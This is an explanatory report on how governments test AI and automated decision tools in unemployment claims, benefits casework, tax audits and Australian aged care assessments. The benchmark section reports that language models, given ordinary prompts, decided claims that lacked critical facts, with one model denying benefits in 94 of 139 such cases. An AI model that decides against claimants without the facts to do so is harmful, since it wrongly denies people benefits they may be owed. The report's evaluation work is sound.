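The results were more hopeful for the two adjudicators who said that the tool often helped them spot new topics. Their questionnaires were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, and the gap disappeared when they used it. If this holds up, the tool could make a claimant's chances depend less on which adjudicator handles the case. But the researchers formed this group from survey answers given after the trial, and all 96 comparisons behind the result concern just these two people. Newly hired adjudicators would be the natural group for a second trial.

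*Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the work, reports that the project won a national award. Its praise for the decision to test the tool and publish the results is fair, but it also refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions", although the trial did not find that the tool sped them up.

### When the right answer is to ask for more facts

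A more ambitious tool would decide the claim, but it would first have to recognise when it lacks the facts to do so. In April 2026, another RegLab team (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues) tested this ability in *Learning When Not to Decide* with 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, which it wrote with the help of the state's training materials. The team omitted one to four critical facts from each of 139 questions, so the correct response was that the adjudicator needed more information. The other 111 contained all the facts needed for an answer.

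One of the paper's cases shows why this is difficult. An employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25 because of its budget, and the worker quits within a week. The cut is 29%, and the usual local rate for the job is $32 to $38, so granting benefits looks like the obvious answer.

State guidance also requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. To judge reasonableness, the adjudicator has to consider whether the cut applied to one person or to everyone in the same kind of job, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted it. The file mentions a budget problem but doesn't record whether anyone else took a cut. The cut would look much more reasonable if the whole department had accepted $25 to keep the firm open. The file doesn't record an objection either, though quitting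 so soon suggests one. An adjudicator would write to the employer before deciding.

The researchers gave the same statutes and official guidance to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents. With an ordinary prompt, the four systems averaged 15% on the open cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant.

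The team then gave three of the models stricter instructions, including an explicit order to withhold a decision when critical information was missing. The last column of the table recalculates each overall score as if 87% of cases were open, which is the share of claims on which Colorado's adjudicators asked for more facts.

| System | Complete cases | Open cases | All 250 cases | If 87% were open |
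|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 3, ordinary prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% | 25% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% | 37% |
| NotebookLM, ordinary prompt | 90% | 8% | 44% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stricter prompt | 90% | 44% | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3, stricter prompt | 88% | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| GPT 5.2, stricter prompt | 68% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
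| Checklist method | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Always asking for more facts | 0% | 100% | 56% | 87% |

The stricter prompt helped every model on open cases, but GPT 5.2 then withheld decisions on many complete ones, and its score on those cases fell from 85% to 68%. When the researchers modified five established prompting techniques by adding instructions to look for missing facts, scores on complete cases ranged from 50% to 74%.

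The checklist method runs a language model separately for each of three steps. The first lists what the law and guidance require. The second marks each item as satisfied by the facts or not addressed. The third reviews that work, much as a supervisor would, and either allows a decision or reports what is missing. In the pay-cut case, the useful output would be a question for the employer about who else had taken the cut. The method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on open cases from 8% to 89%. Merging the review into the second step lowered the score to 70%.

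Afane and colleagues expect the method's advantage to be larger in practice, where more cases are open than in their test. The last column supports this for most of the systems, but against GPT 5.2 with the stricter prompt, the advantage shrinks from nine points to two. A program that never decided anything would also score 87%, so an agency should ask a supplier for the two accuracy rates separately. The 87% is a rough estimate of how many claims are really open, since adjudicators may ask unnecessary questions.

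Newer models have since replaced those in the test. By December 2026, the strongest public models from the same companies were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the 15% figure may not apply to them. The team has released its questions and code, so the test is easy to repeat, but outsiders would have to do so without the state's adjudication guide, which is confidential. A test using real files would be harder because real claimants and employers contradict each other and leave things vague, whereas in the benchmark a fact is either stated or missing.

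### Planting wrong answers in Los Angeles

A trial in Los Angeles deliberately varied the quality of the tool it tested, which the Colorado trial had not done. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 nonprofit caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance and other benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. The team had built the questions from common errors in the federal quality control data and checked them with former state auditors.

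A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggested answers from a simulated chatbot and were randomly assigned to different levels of chatbot accuracy, from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without chatbot suggestions, 57% with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots, and 76% with suggestions from the most accurate. With a good chatbot, they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, they got only 65% right even with a perfect chatbot. Caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was, as the correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04. Suggestions made little difference to speed, with a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

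Wrong suggestions did real damage. The researchers examined the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong one:

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. On an easy question, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one costs about 45. If the chatbot is right a share *a* of the time, it breaks even when

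10.4 × a = 45.3 × (1 − a)

which gives an accuracy of 81%. On hard questions the same calculation gives 17%. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81% is rough, but the difference between the two is large. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the study, scored 85% with it on the multiple-choice questions and 76% when the questions were open-ended. A chatbot at that level could help caseworkers with unfamiliar rules and still mislead them about rules they already know.

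The Los Angeles study found a clear gain and the Colorado study found none, probably as much because of how the comparisons were set up as because of the technology. The Los Angeles caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, although in ordinary work they could have checked a policy manual. Colorado's adjudicators were specialists who had the claim in front of them. The Los Angeles researchers also chose the best available chatbot answers, and caseworkers did not have to write prompts.

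Nava also ran its real chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that about 65% of those with access used it, and that these users sent an average of 14 prompts each. Use fell over time and varied by site. The report's headline estimate, that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%, is a relative gain, in line with the experiment's rise of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%. It applies only to questions on which a caseworker sees the chatbot's answer. If a caseworker handled 20 questions a week and put one of them to the chatbot, about the average rate of use, overall accuracy would rise by roughly one percentage point.

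Interviews explain some of the decline. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some caseworkers needed the chatbot only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others thought they already knew the answer, or worried that the rules behind a reply were out of date. That reluctance may have protected their clients on easy questions.

### Canada's tax helpline

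Auditors can also test officials and software by asking them questions with known answers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada did this for *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Its staff made 167 calls between February and May 2025, asking general tax and benefit questions that didn't involve decisions about anyone's case. Agents accurately answered 17% of individual tax questions, 56% of benefit questions and 54% of business tax questions. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, because equally good ones would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in eight. The agency had been reporting accuracy and call quality of over 87% since 2019. The difference is partly because about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account,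 and agents mostly handle those better. Accuracy and completeness also counted for only 9% of an agent's appraisal, against 45% for call length and keeping to the schedule. The agency agreed with the recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

The Canada Revenue Agency replaced its chatbot, Charlie, with a generative AI version in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) reports that the agency put the new version's accuracy at about 90% in testing before release, but said it couldn't confirm the real figure without reviewing every interaction. The agency could estimate that figure to within about five percentage points from a random sample of about 140 conversations.

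### What a trial leaves out

Colorado's trial tested how much difference the tool made, and found that it changed the quality of questionnaires little. Unlike the audit of automated death benefits, the trial didn't measure how often claimants receive a wrong decision, with or without the tool. Nobody answers the new questions on a closed claim, so a trial of this kind also can't measure the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision or the appeal rate, which the researchers list as matters for later work.

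A trial of 200 claims can miss rare cases as easily as an audit's sample can. The trial also covered only people who had quit, so the results don't show how the tool handles a dismissal for misconduct. The Los Angeles method of planting errors would help, because researchers can write the rare case themselves and watch what the adjudicator does with a bad draft.

A trial of a few weeks also cannot show what happens after a year, when the law has changed, the supplier has updated the model, and adjudicators are editing less carefully or have stopped using the tool. A backlog might make them accept more drafts unchanged, a form of reliance that became a serious problem in Australia's aged care assessments. It could equally make the tool more valuable, as Magesh and colleagues expect, because the alternative would be a hurried questionnaire from a new employee instead of a careful one from a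 volunteer.

A randomised trial on live claims, like the one VBA could run for disability claims, would answer several of these questions if reviewers scored the finished decisions as the federal audit does. By the same sample size formula, the trial would need about 1,090 decisions in each group to detect a fall in failed decisions from 25% to 20%, and more if adjudicators differ as widely as Colorado's did. At the audit's usual pace of 100 decisions a quarter, reviewers would need more than five years to read them all.

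## Keeping a random set of cases for officials in tax administration

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed prospective benchmarking after studying how US federal agencies use AI. An agency that adopts a tool sets aside a random group of cases, which officials decide in the ordinary way without seeing the software's output. It then compares the results with those from the cases that used the tool. Colorado's trial made a similar comparison on closed claims over a few weeks, but prospective benchmarking would use live cases and continue for as long as the agency uses the software.

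The Social Security Administration, for example, would switch off its Insight software for a random set of judges' drafts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, would have its investigators examine some firms without the software's risk scores. Random selection matters because volunteers differ from everyone else. When the Social Security Administration tested a way of grouping similar cases, it compared branches that chose to adopt the method with branches that refused, so the adopters' better results could have come from keener managers.

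### What nobody examines

Tax authorities particularly need a random set of cases because their software often decides which returns an official will look at. Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns, the software picks 1,000, and officials find errors in 800 of those. The software looks excellent, but nobody has examined the other 99,000 returns. If 1% of them contain errors, the software found 800 of 1,790 faulty returns, or 45%. If 5% do, it found 800 of 5,750, or 14%. The office would see the same 80% success rate either way.

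Officials label a return right or wrong only if a person or system selected it for examination, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If the error rate among unexamined returns could be either 1% or 5%, a random sample of 1,000 of them would easily show which, since it would contain about 10 errors in the first case and 50 in the second. The random sample of households in food assistance serves the same purpose for benefit payments.

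Selective labels also affect later versions of the software, which are trained mainly on the kinds of case that officials examined before. Engstrom and Ho give the example of a network of investment advisers that the SEC has already prosecuted. A model trained on that case might keep giving similar firms high risk scores, whereas an investigator would take the prosecution into account. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the SEC's automated flags with investigators' own reading of the same disclosures, particularly those that the software had not flagged.

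### The random returns in German law

German tax offices use a filter that checks each income tax return for risks, such as a figure very different from the previous year's. If it finds none, the system can issue the tax assessment without an official seeing the return. If it finds a risk, it sends an official a prompt, and officials normally deal only with the prompts.

Since a reform in 2016, section 88 of Germany's Fiscal Code has set minimum conditions for these systems. They must select a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine comprehensively, though the Code doesn't define what number is sufficient. Officials must also review the returns that the software flags and be able to choose others themselves, and the authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

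Keeping a random set of cases for officials is close to prospective benchmarking, with two differences. The law requires a full examination of the random returns, which goes beyond ordinary practice. But officials still see the software's prompts, so they don't form an independent view.

Rhineland-Palatinate, whose tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, set its random quota at 3%, then cut it to 2% from the 2018 tax year, in line with the other states. At 2%, the quota would still cover about 26,000 returns a year. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit court, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, examined how officials handled such returns. The auditors reviewed 488 randomly selected assessments from four tax offices and found defects in 293 (60%).

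The 60% figure covers failures to investigate the facts as well as legal mistakes, so it isn't the share of people who received a wrong tax bill. On balance, the offices had set the tax about €175,000 too low, or roughly €360 per assessment. More seriously, officials had tried to establish further facts in only one case in five. Taxpayers no longer have to send in most of their receipts, so an official who asks for nothing can check very little. Even when a commuting claim looked doubtful, officials didn't check the distance to work or the number of days travelled. The auditors found no difference in scope or depth between these examinations and ordinary ones.

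This weakens the whole evaluation system, because the national working groups that adjust the filter rely largely on the random returns. If 10% of those returns contained an error that only a request for documents would reveal, officials who requested documents in one case in five would find errors in about 2%. The filter would seem to miss only a fifth of the errors it actually misses. In nearly 40% of the cases the auditors reviewed, the offices had also recorded the taxpayer's figures incorrectly and hadn't marked the changes that officials made. Evaluators need both the original and corrected figures to learn what the filter missed.

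The state's tax office replied that most of the cases predated new training, and that officials were now changing more of the random returns. It agreed to review its instructions but rejected the audit court's proposal that a section head sign off on each random case, because this did not fit a national scheme for signatures then in preparation.

Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar weaknesses. In 2022, Bavaria's finance ministry decided against special quality teams for randomly selected returns, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), from Bavaria's audit office, points out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so no such evidence could be expected. The ministry could have tested the idea itself by giving a random half of the returns to a quality team. Germany's experience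 suggests that a law can make an agency draw a random sample, but officials will examine it like the rest of their work unless someone checks how they do it.

### How random audits exposed a racial disparity

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a National Research Program that draws a stratified random sample of tax returns and examines them almost line by line. The program selected between 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014. For tax year 2014, these made up about 2% of all the returns the IRS audited. The rest were selected for operational audits, which the IRS aims at returns it has some reason to examine.

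*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a study that used the random audits to examine how the IRS chose which claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to low- and middle-income workers, to audit. In 2014, about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came through the Dependent Database, a set of rules and risk scores whose selections no official reviewed. The IRS did most EITC audits by mail and about two-thirds before paying the refund, so those claimants had to wait for the money.

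The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race. The researchers, who included IRS and Treasury staff, therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates across about 148 million returns in two ways. A weighted average counts someone with a 30% probability of being Black as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black one:

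Gap = Σbᵢyᵢ/Σbᵢ − Σ(1 − bᵢ)yᵢ/Σ(1 − bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the estimated probability that taxpayer i is Black, and yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. This estimate understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The alternative is to fit a straight line to audit rates against the probability and use its slope as the gap. The slope overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with names and addresses more typical of Black taxpayers face more audits. Both patterns appeared in North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

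Those estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the IRS audited only 0.54% of all returns. It audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity came from audits by mail, according to SIEPR, and GAO's *Tax Enforcement* cites an estimate that audits of EITC returns accounted for 78% of it. Among claimants, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports the finding as shares, with Black taxpayers making 21% of EITC claims and receiving 43% of the audits. These shares give a similar ratio:

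(0.43/0.21)/(0.57/0.79) ≈ 2.8

A gap in audit rates doesn't by itself show that the IRS was choosing badly, because one group might have made larger errors. Operational audits can't settle this because they cover only the returns that the IRS selected, and a mail audit usually examines just a few items. A taxpayer who doesn't reply generally loses the disputed item, so some recorded errors may reflect only an unanswered letter, as many of Michigan's fraud findings did.

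The random audits cover all kinds of returns, including those that the IRS would never have picked. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax. In their simulations, choosing returns to find the most underreported tax led to a lower audit rate for Black claimants than for others. Choosing returns to find overclaimed credits, which was the aim of the Dependent Database, led to a higher rate.

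The aim affects who is audited first. For example, a plumber might hide most of his income and underpay by $9,000, including $2,000 in EITC he shouldn't have received. A woman might claim $3,000 in credits for a nephew who lived with her for only five months, when the rules require more than half the year. A program that ranks returns by overclaimed credits would audit the woman first, while one that ranks them by total underreported tax would audit the plumber first. Among EITC claimants, the people with the most underreported tax were disproportionately non-Black, while Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

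The disparity therefore came largely from a policy choice, and a test of how well the program found overclaimed credits would not have revealed it. The program's design also seems to have contributed, because the gap was larger than differences in overclaiming could explain. The IRS keeps its model confidential, so the evidence on this point comes from the researchers' simulations. If the program's aim changed, the IRS would detect more underreported tax, but each audit would cost more because it would have to examine more business income.

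### What the IRS changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), describes the response. The IRS introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database for returns processed in 2024. It also planned to pilot two machine learning models. One would serve as an alternative to the database, and the other, following the Stanford finding, would look for incorrect business expenses on returns that claim credits.

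The largest change was in the number of audits. The division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, or 53% fewer. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

Fewer audits meant fewer frozen refunds, but the drop in volume doesn't show that selection became fairer. If the IRS had been auditing 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others, halving the audits without changing how it chose them would lower those rates to 1.5% and 0.5%. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be audited at three times the rate of others. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goals for reducing the disparity, which left it free to choose a measure after seeing the results.

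The IRS judged its audits by the money assessed, the revenue protected and the share that ended with no change to the return, all measured only on returns it had selected. It planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most audits had closed, but had not decided how to use the results. It accepted TIGTA's recommendation to define measures and promised to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. A Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), had called the changes promising but couldn't tell from the available data whether they would reduce the disparity.

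### How many cases to reserve

Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases an agency should reserve and how often it should repeat the comparison. The answer to the first question depends on the size of the difference that the agency wants to detect. Suppose that officials are wrong in 8% of the reserved cases and the software is wrong in 6% of a random sample of its own, and that independent reviewers have established the right answers. With n cases in each sample, the standard error of the difference is

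√(0.08 × 0.92/n + 0.06 × 0.94/n)

With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard error is 1.14 percentage points, so the two-point difference is 1.75 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for 95% confidence. With 4,000 cases in each, the standard error is 0.57 points and the difference is 3.5 standard errors, which would almost never occur by chance.

A real difference of this size, with the software making a quarter fewer errors than staff, would pass the 95% test about 42% of the time with samples of 1,000 and 94% of the time with samples of 4,000. An agency that reserved 1,000 cases would therefore miss it more often than not.

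Rhineland-Palatinate's 2% sample provides more than six times the 4,000 returns needed in this example. An office with 20,000 cases a year would have to reserve a fifth of them to reach that number, or collect cases over several years while the software and the law changed.

### Cost and unequal treatment

Reserved cases take staff time that software is supposed to save. If a full examination took one extra hour, 26,000 returns would take about 16 people a year, and 4,000 would take two or three. A state would learn more from 4,000 thorough examinations than from 26,000 ordinary ones. But fewer examinations would weaken the deterrent effect, which the state's tax office gave as the other purpose of random selection.

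If the software is better than the staff, reserving cases also means accepting worse decisions in them. At the error rates above, officials would make about 80 more mistakes in 4,000 cases than the software would. If the rates were reversed, an agency that automated 100,000 decisions a year without a benchmark would unknowingly make about 2,000 extra mistakes a year. Engstrom and Ho accept that the objection is strongest for technology already supported by good evidence. An agency could start with a large reserve and reduce it as evidence accumulates, keeping enough cases to notice if the software gets worse.

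The benchmark also requires people who can still do the work by hand. IRS officials told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff was conducting fewer audits, which left less data for training AI models, according to FedScoop. The IRS might shelve one model for flagging returns because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. Engstrom and Ho list preserving expertise among the benefits of their proposal, since officials who regularly decide whole cases keep the skill to do so.

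Reserving cases at random also means treating similar people differently. A family might wait weeks for an official while its neighbours receive an automated decision overnight. In taxation, someone whose return looked perfectly normal may have to find a year's receipts. The main defence of random selection is that it gives everyone known odds that don't depend on race or on an official's suspicions. The burden is still unequal, because a frozen refund hurts a low-paid family more than a wealthy one. Tax authorities can pay the refund first and examine the return afterwards, as the IRS planned to do in its pilots. Benefit agencies could give reserved cases priority, but the comparison would then not show how much time the software saves, a problem that also affected VBA's trial of its evidence tool.

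### When the official is wrong

An official's decision is not necessarily the correct one. Colorado's adjudicators differed widely from one another, and officials can also share a bias. Take officials who get 8% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and software that gets 6% wrong, with no connection between the cases on which each fails. They will disagree in

0.08 × 0.94 + 0.92 × 0.06 ≈ 13%

of cases. An agency that treated its officials as always right would put the software's error rate at 13%, more than twice the true figure, and might reject the more accurate option.

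A re-decision audit by a panel solves much of this problem. The software also processes the reserved cases, but officials don't see its results. The panel then decides the cases on which the two disagree, without knowing which answer came from the software. The comparison doesn't need the other cases, because matching yes-or-no answers are either both right or both wrong. If the official alone was wrong in *a* cases and the software alone in *b* cases, their error rates differ by about (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*) standard errors. The table shows the results for 1,000 reserved cases.

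| | Errors unrelated | Errors often on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the official wrong | 75 | 40 |
| Only the software wrong | 55 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Cases for the panel | 130 | 60 |
| Difference in standard errors | 1.75 | 2.58 |

If the official and the software tend to fail on the same difficult cases, the panel has less to read and 1,000 cases can be enough. This design suits end-to-end automation. In decision support, the agency also needs to measure how the official reacts to the software, so it needs separate groups of cases handled with and without it.

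Panels make mistakes too. If three members each had an independent 8% chance of error, the majority would be wrong in about 1.8% of cases (3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³). The improvement is much smaller if the members share a misunderstanding of the law. The panel also never sees the 40 cases in the last column that the official and the software both got wrong. Engstrom and Ho worry that officials who have worked with software like Insight will learn to look only for the faults it flags. High agreement would then be a poor sign of quality. They recommend including people with long experience from before the software arrived. An agency could also send the panel a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed.

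Officials may also have an interest in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might take unusual care with reserved cases, and those who like the software might try to reach the answer they expect it to give. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams review the cases, which makes it harder for one person to distort the comparison. They also point out that unusually careful work is useful because the software can learn from it. But such work makes the comparison less relevant to applicants, who would otherwise have received the officials' ordinary work.

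### The IRS and memorandum M-25-21

Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress, the courts or the president could push agencies to benchmark their software. They expect little from voluntary action, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a reward called "deference to audit". Courts would review whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would give its decisions more weight if it had.

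The federal rule now in force is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including a documented assessment of each system's purpose, data quality and potential effects. Agencies must safely stop using any AI function that does not follow these practices. According to Caputo, federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses at the IRS in June 2025, and the IRS's inventory listed 225 that December.

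In 2026, the tax inspector general checked five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on, as ExecutiveGov (2026) reports. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the memorandum. Four of the five had no records of data quality tests. Staff said their teams had checked the data and found it fit for use, but the checks varied between systems. All five took data from an internal warehouse that has a warning on its web page not to use it instead of the source systems for operational decisions.

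The EITC audits show how gaps in data can affect people, though missing records don't prove that a system selects the wrong returns. IRS files often lacked parents' Social Security numbers, particularly those of Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that a child qualified. The IRS told TIGTA that this had probably raised the audit rate of Black taxpayers relative to others. The IRS has since filled many of the gaps, though more for mothers than for fathers. A routine test for missing data in each group could have revealed the problem before the software selected anyone.

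IRS managers said that, as of July 2026, the Treasury had not sent them guidance on applying the memorandum. The IRS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations. It introduced standard data quality checks in July and promised to complete the impact assessments by November. IRS policy also calls for independent reviews of every high-impact use.

Engstrom and Ho distinguish impact assessments, which usually predict a system's effects before an agency adopts it, from benchmarking, which measures the effects once the system is in use. The IRS could add measured results to its assessments by running each selection model on the returns from its random audits. It could record how much of the underreported tax the model would have found and which taxpayers it would have selected.

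## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm

Officials who assess older Australians for care at home interview each person and enter the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, fixed rules have determined the person's level of funding and place in the queue from those answers. Assessors can't change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong.

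### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for help such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening, partly to keep older people out of residential care. The assessment interview covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and can draw on 11 established clinical tests, including a mobility index and a screening test for cognition. A classification algorithm then places the person in one of eight levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, according to the expert commentary *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* in the Hindustan Times. Being placed one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

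A separate priority algorithm determines how long the person waits for funding. In mid-2026, urgent applicants received funding within a month, medium-priority applicants waited five to six months, and standard applicants waited seven to eight, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Waits had fallen since the previous figures, but the government had also added 83,000 places in a year, so the shorter waits are not evidence that the software works well.

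Legally, an official called an assessment delegate makes the decision, but the Aged Care Act 2024 requires delegates to classify people by the method the rules prescribe, which is the algorithm. The system is somewhere between decision support and end-to-end automation, because people supply the answers and issue the decision but nobody can alter the algorithm's result in between.

*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, shows that officials were still settling a summary of the override rules on 14 October 2025, about two weeks before the new system began. The department planned to send out a revised manual on 31 October, the day before the system began. Under the manual, assessors could override the tool only to recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life care,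 or a move to residential care. They were not to use an override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The best way to set the scores would have been to assess a large number of people, record the care they later received, and check which amounts of care produced good results at each level of need. The expert commentary found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. Such estimates can be sensible, but experts can disagree.

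The department ran a three-month live trial from April 2023, which collected 22,002 assessments. The consulting firm Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The firm assumed that the system would at first run alongside ordinary funding assessments without determining anyone's funding, and called such a period "prudent". Its review did not cover the modelling itself or whether the software could operate without a human decision-maker, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

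The trial data were also sparse for some assessment tools. Fewer than 3% of participants, or 660 people, completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. Taylor Fry's explanation, that most people probably hadn't met the criteria for those tests, is reasonable. But few assessors used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Cognition was one of the areas where the department most needed good data, because a scoring rule that undervalues memory loss would affect everyone with dementia in the same way.

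The department also points to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the classification algorithm. But even that many assessments can't show whether the funding levels are right unless someone independently judges the needs of the people assessed.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission argued that scrutiny was necessary because automated decisions were affecting people's access to care and what they paid for it (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October.

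Anderson concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, after examining areas including its legal basis, the public explanations, the consultation and the supervision of assessors. He did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that a case like hers illustrates the possible effects of a disputed classification but is not a statistical evaluation.

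The Ombudsman found that the public information didn't adequately explain how answers become results, and called the tool a "technological black box". People wrote the rules, so the department could have published them at any time. It released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but wasn't sure that outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. An expert could easily check by running a few hundred anonymised assessments through the published rules. Because the rules are fixed, every level should match.

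The department's statements about trials and consultation also gave a misleading impression, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian. They seemed to concern the current tool, but Anderson found they described earlier versions under earlier legislation. He found no meaningful consultation on the current model. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, had previously criticised it, saying she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

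Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports Anderson's harshest finding, that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and might still misunderstand them. The override instructions may be an example. The manual told assessors not to use the override function to change a funding level, as if this were a matter of guidance, but the Ombudsman concluded that the law gave them no authority to replace the result.

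The finding on assessors bears most directly on accuracy, because the software applies fixed rules and can't correct a wrong answer that an assessor enters. Checking the software therefore has to include checking the assessors. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Anderson found that the department hadn't enforced the quality control those contracts required, and hadn't verified that all assessors had the mandatory clinical qualifications. He also criticised it for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

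The report made ten recommendations. The main one was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Others included a broad review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The report also supported an independent clinical evaluation, the only one of these steps that would measure the error rate.

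### What the government agreed to

The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower route, which the government expects to begin in January 2027. It would let assessors escalate complex cases to the System Governor, the office responsible for running the aged care system, which may change a result in exceptional circumstances. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and promised to publish it in the first half of 2027. The health and aged care ministers said, "We have heard that the assessment system isn't always getting it right."

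The opposition supports the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which would let qualified assessors change the assessment tool's results. The bill passed the Senate, but the governing Labor party, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, moved to shut down debate there. In November, a Senate committee made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

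### Why 59% is not the error rate

People who disagree with a decision can ask for an internal review. Among the reviews reported in July 2026, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, or 59% of these 224 decisions.

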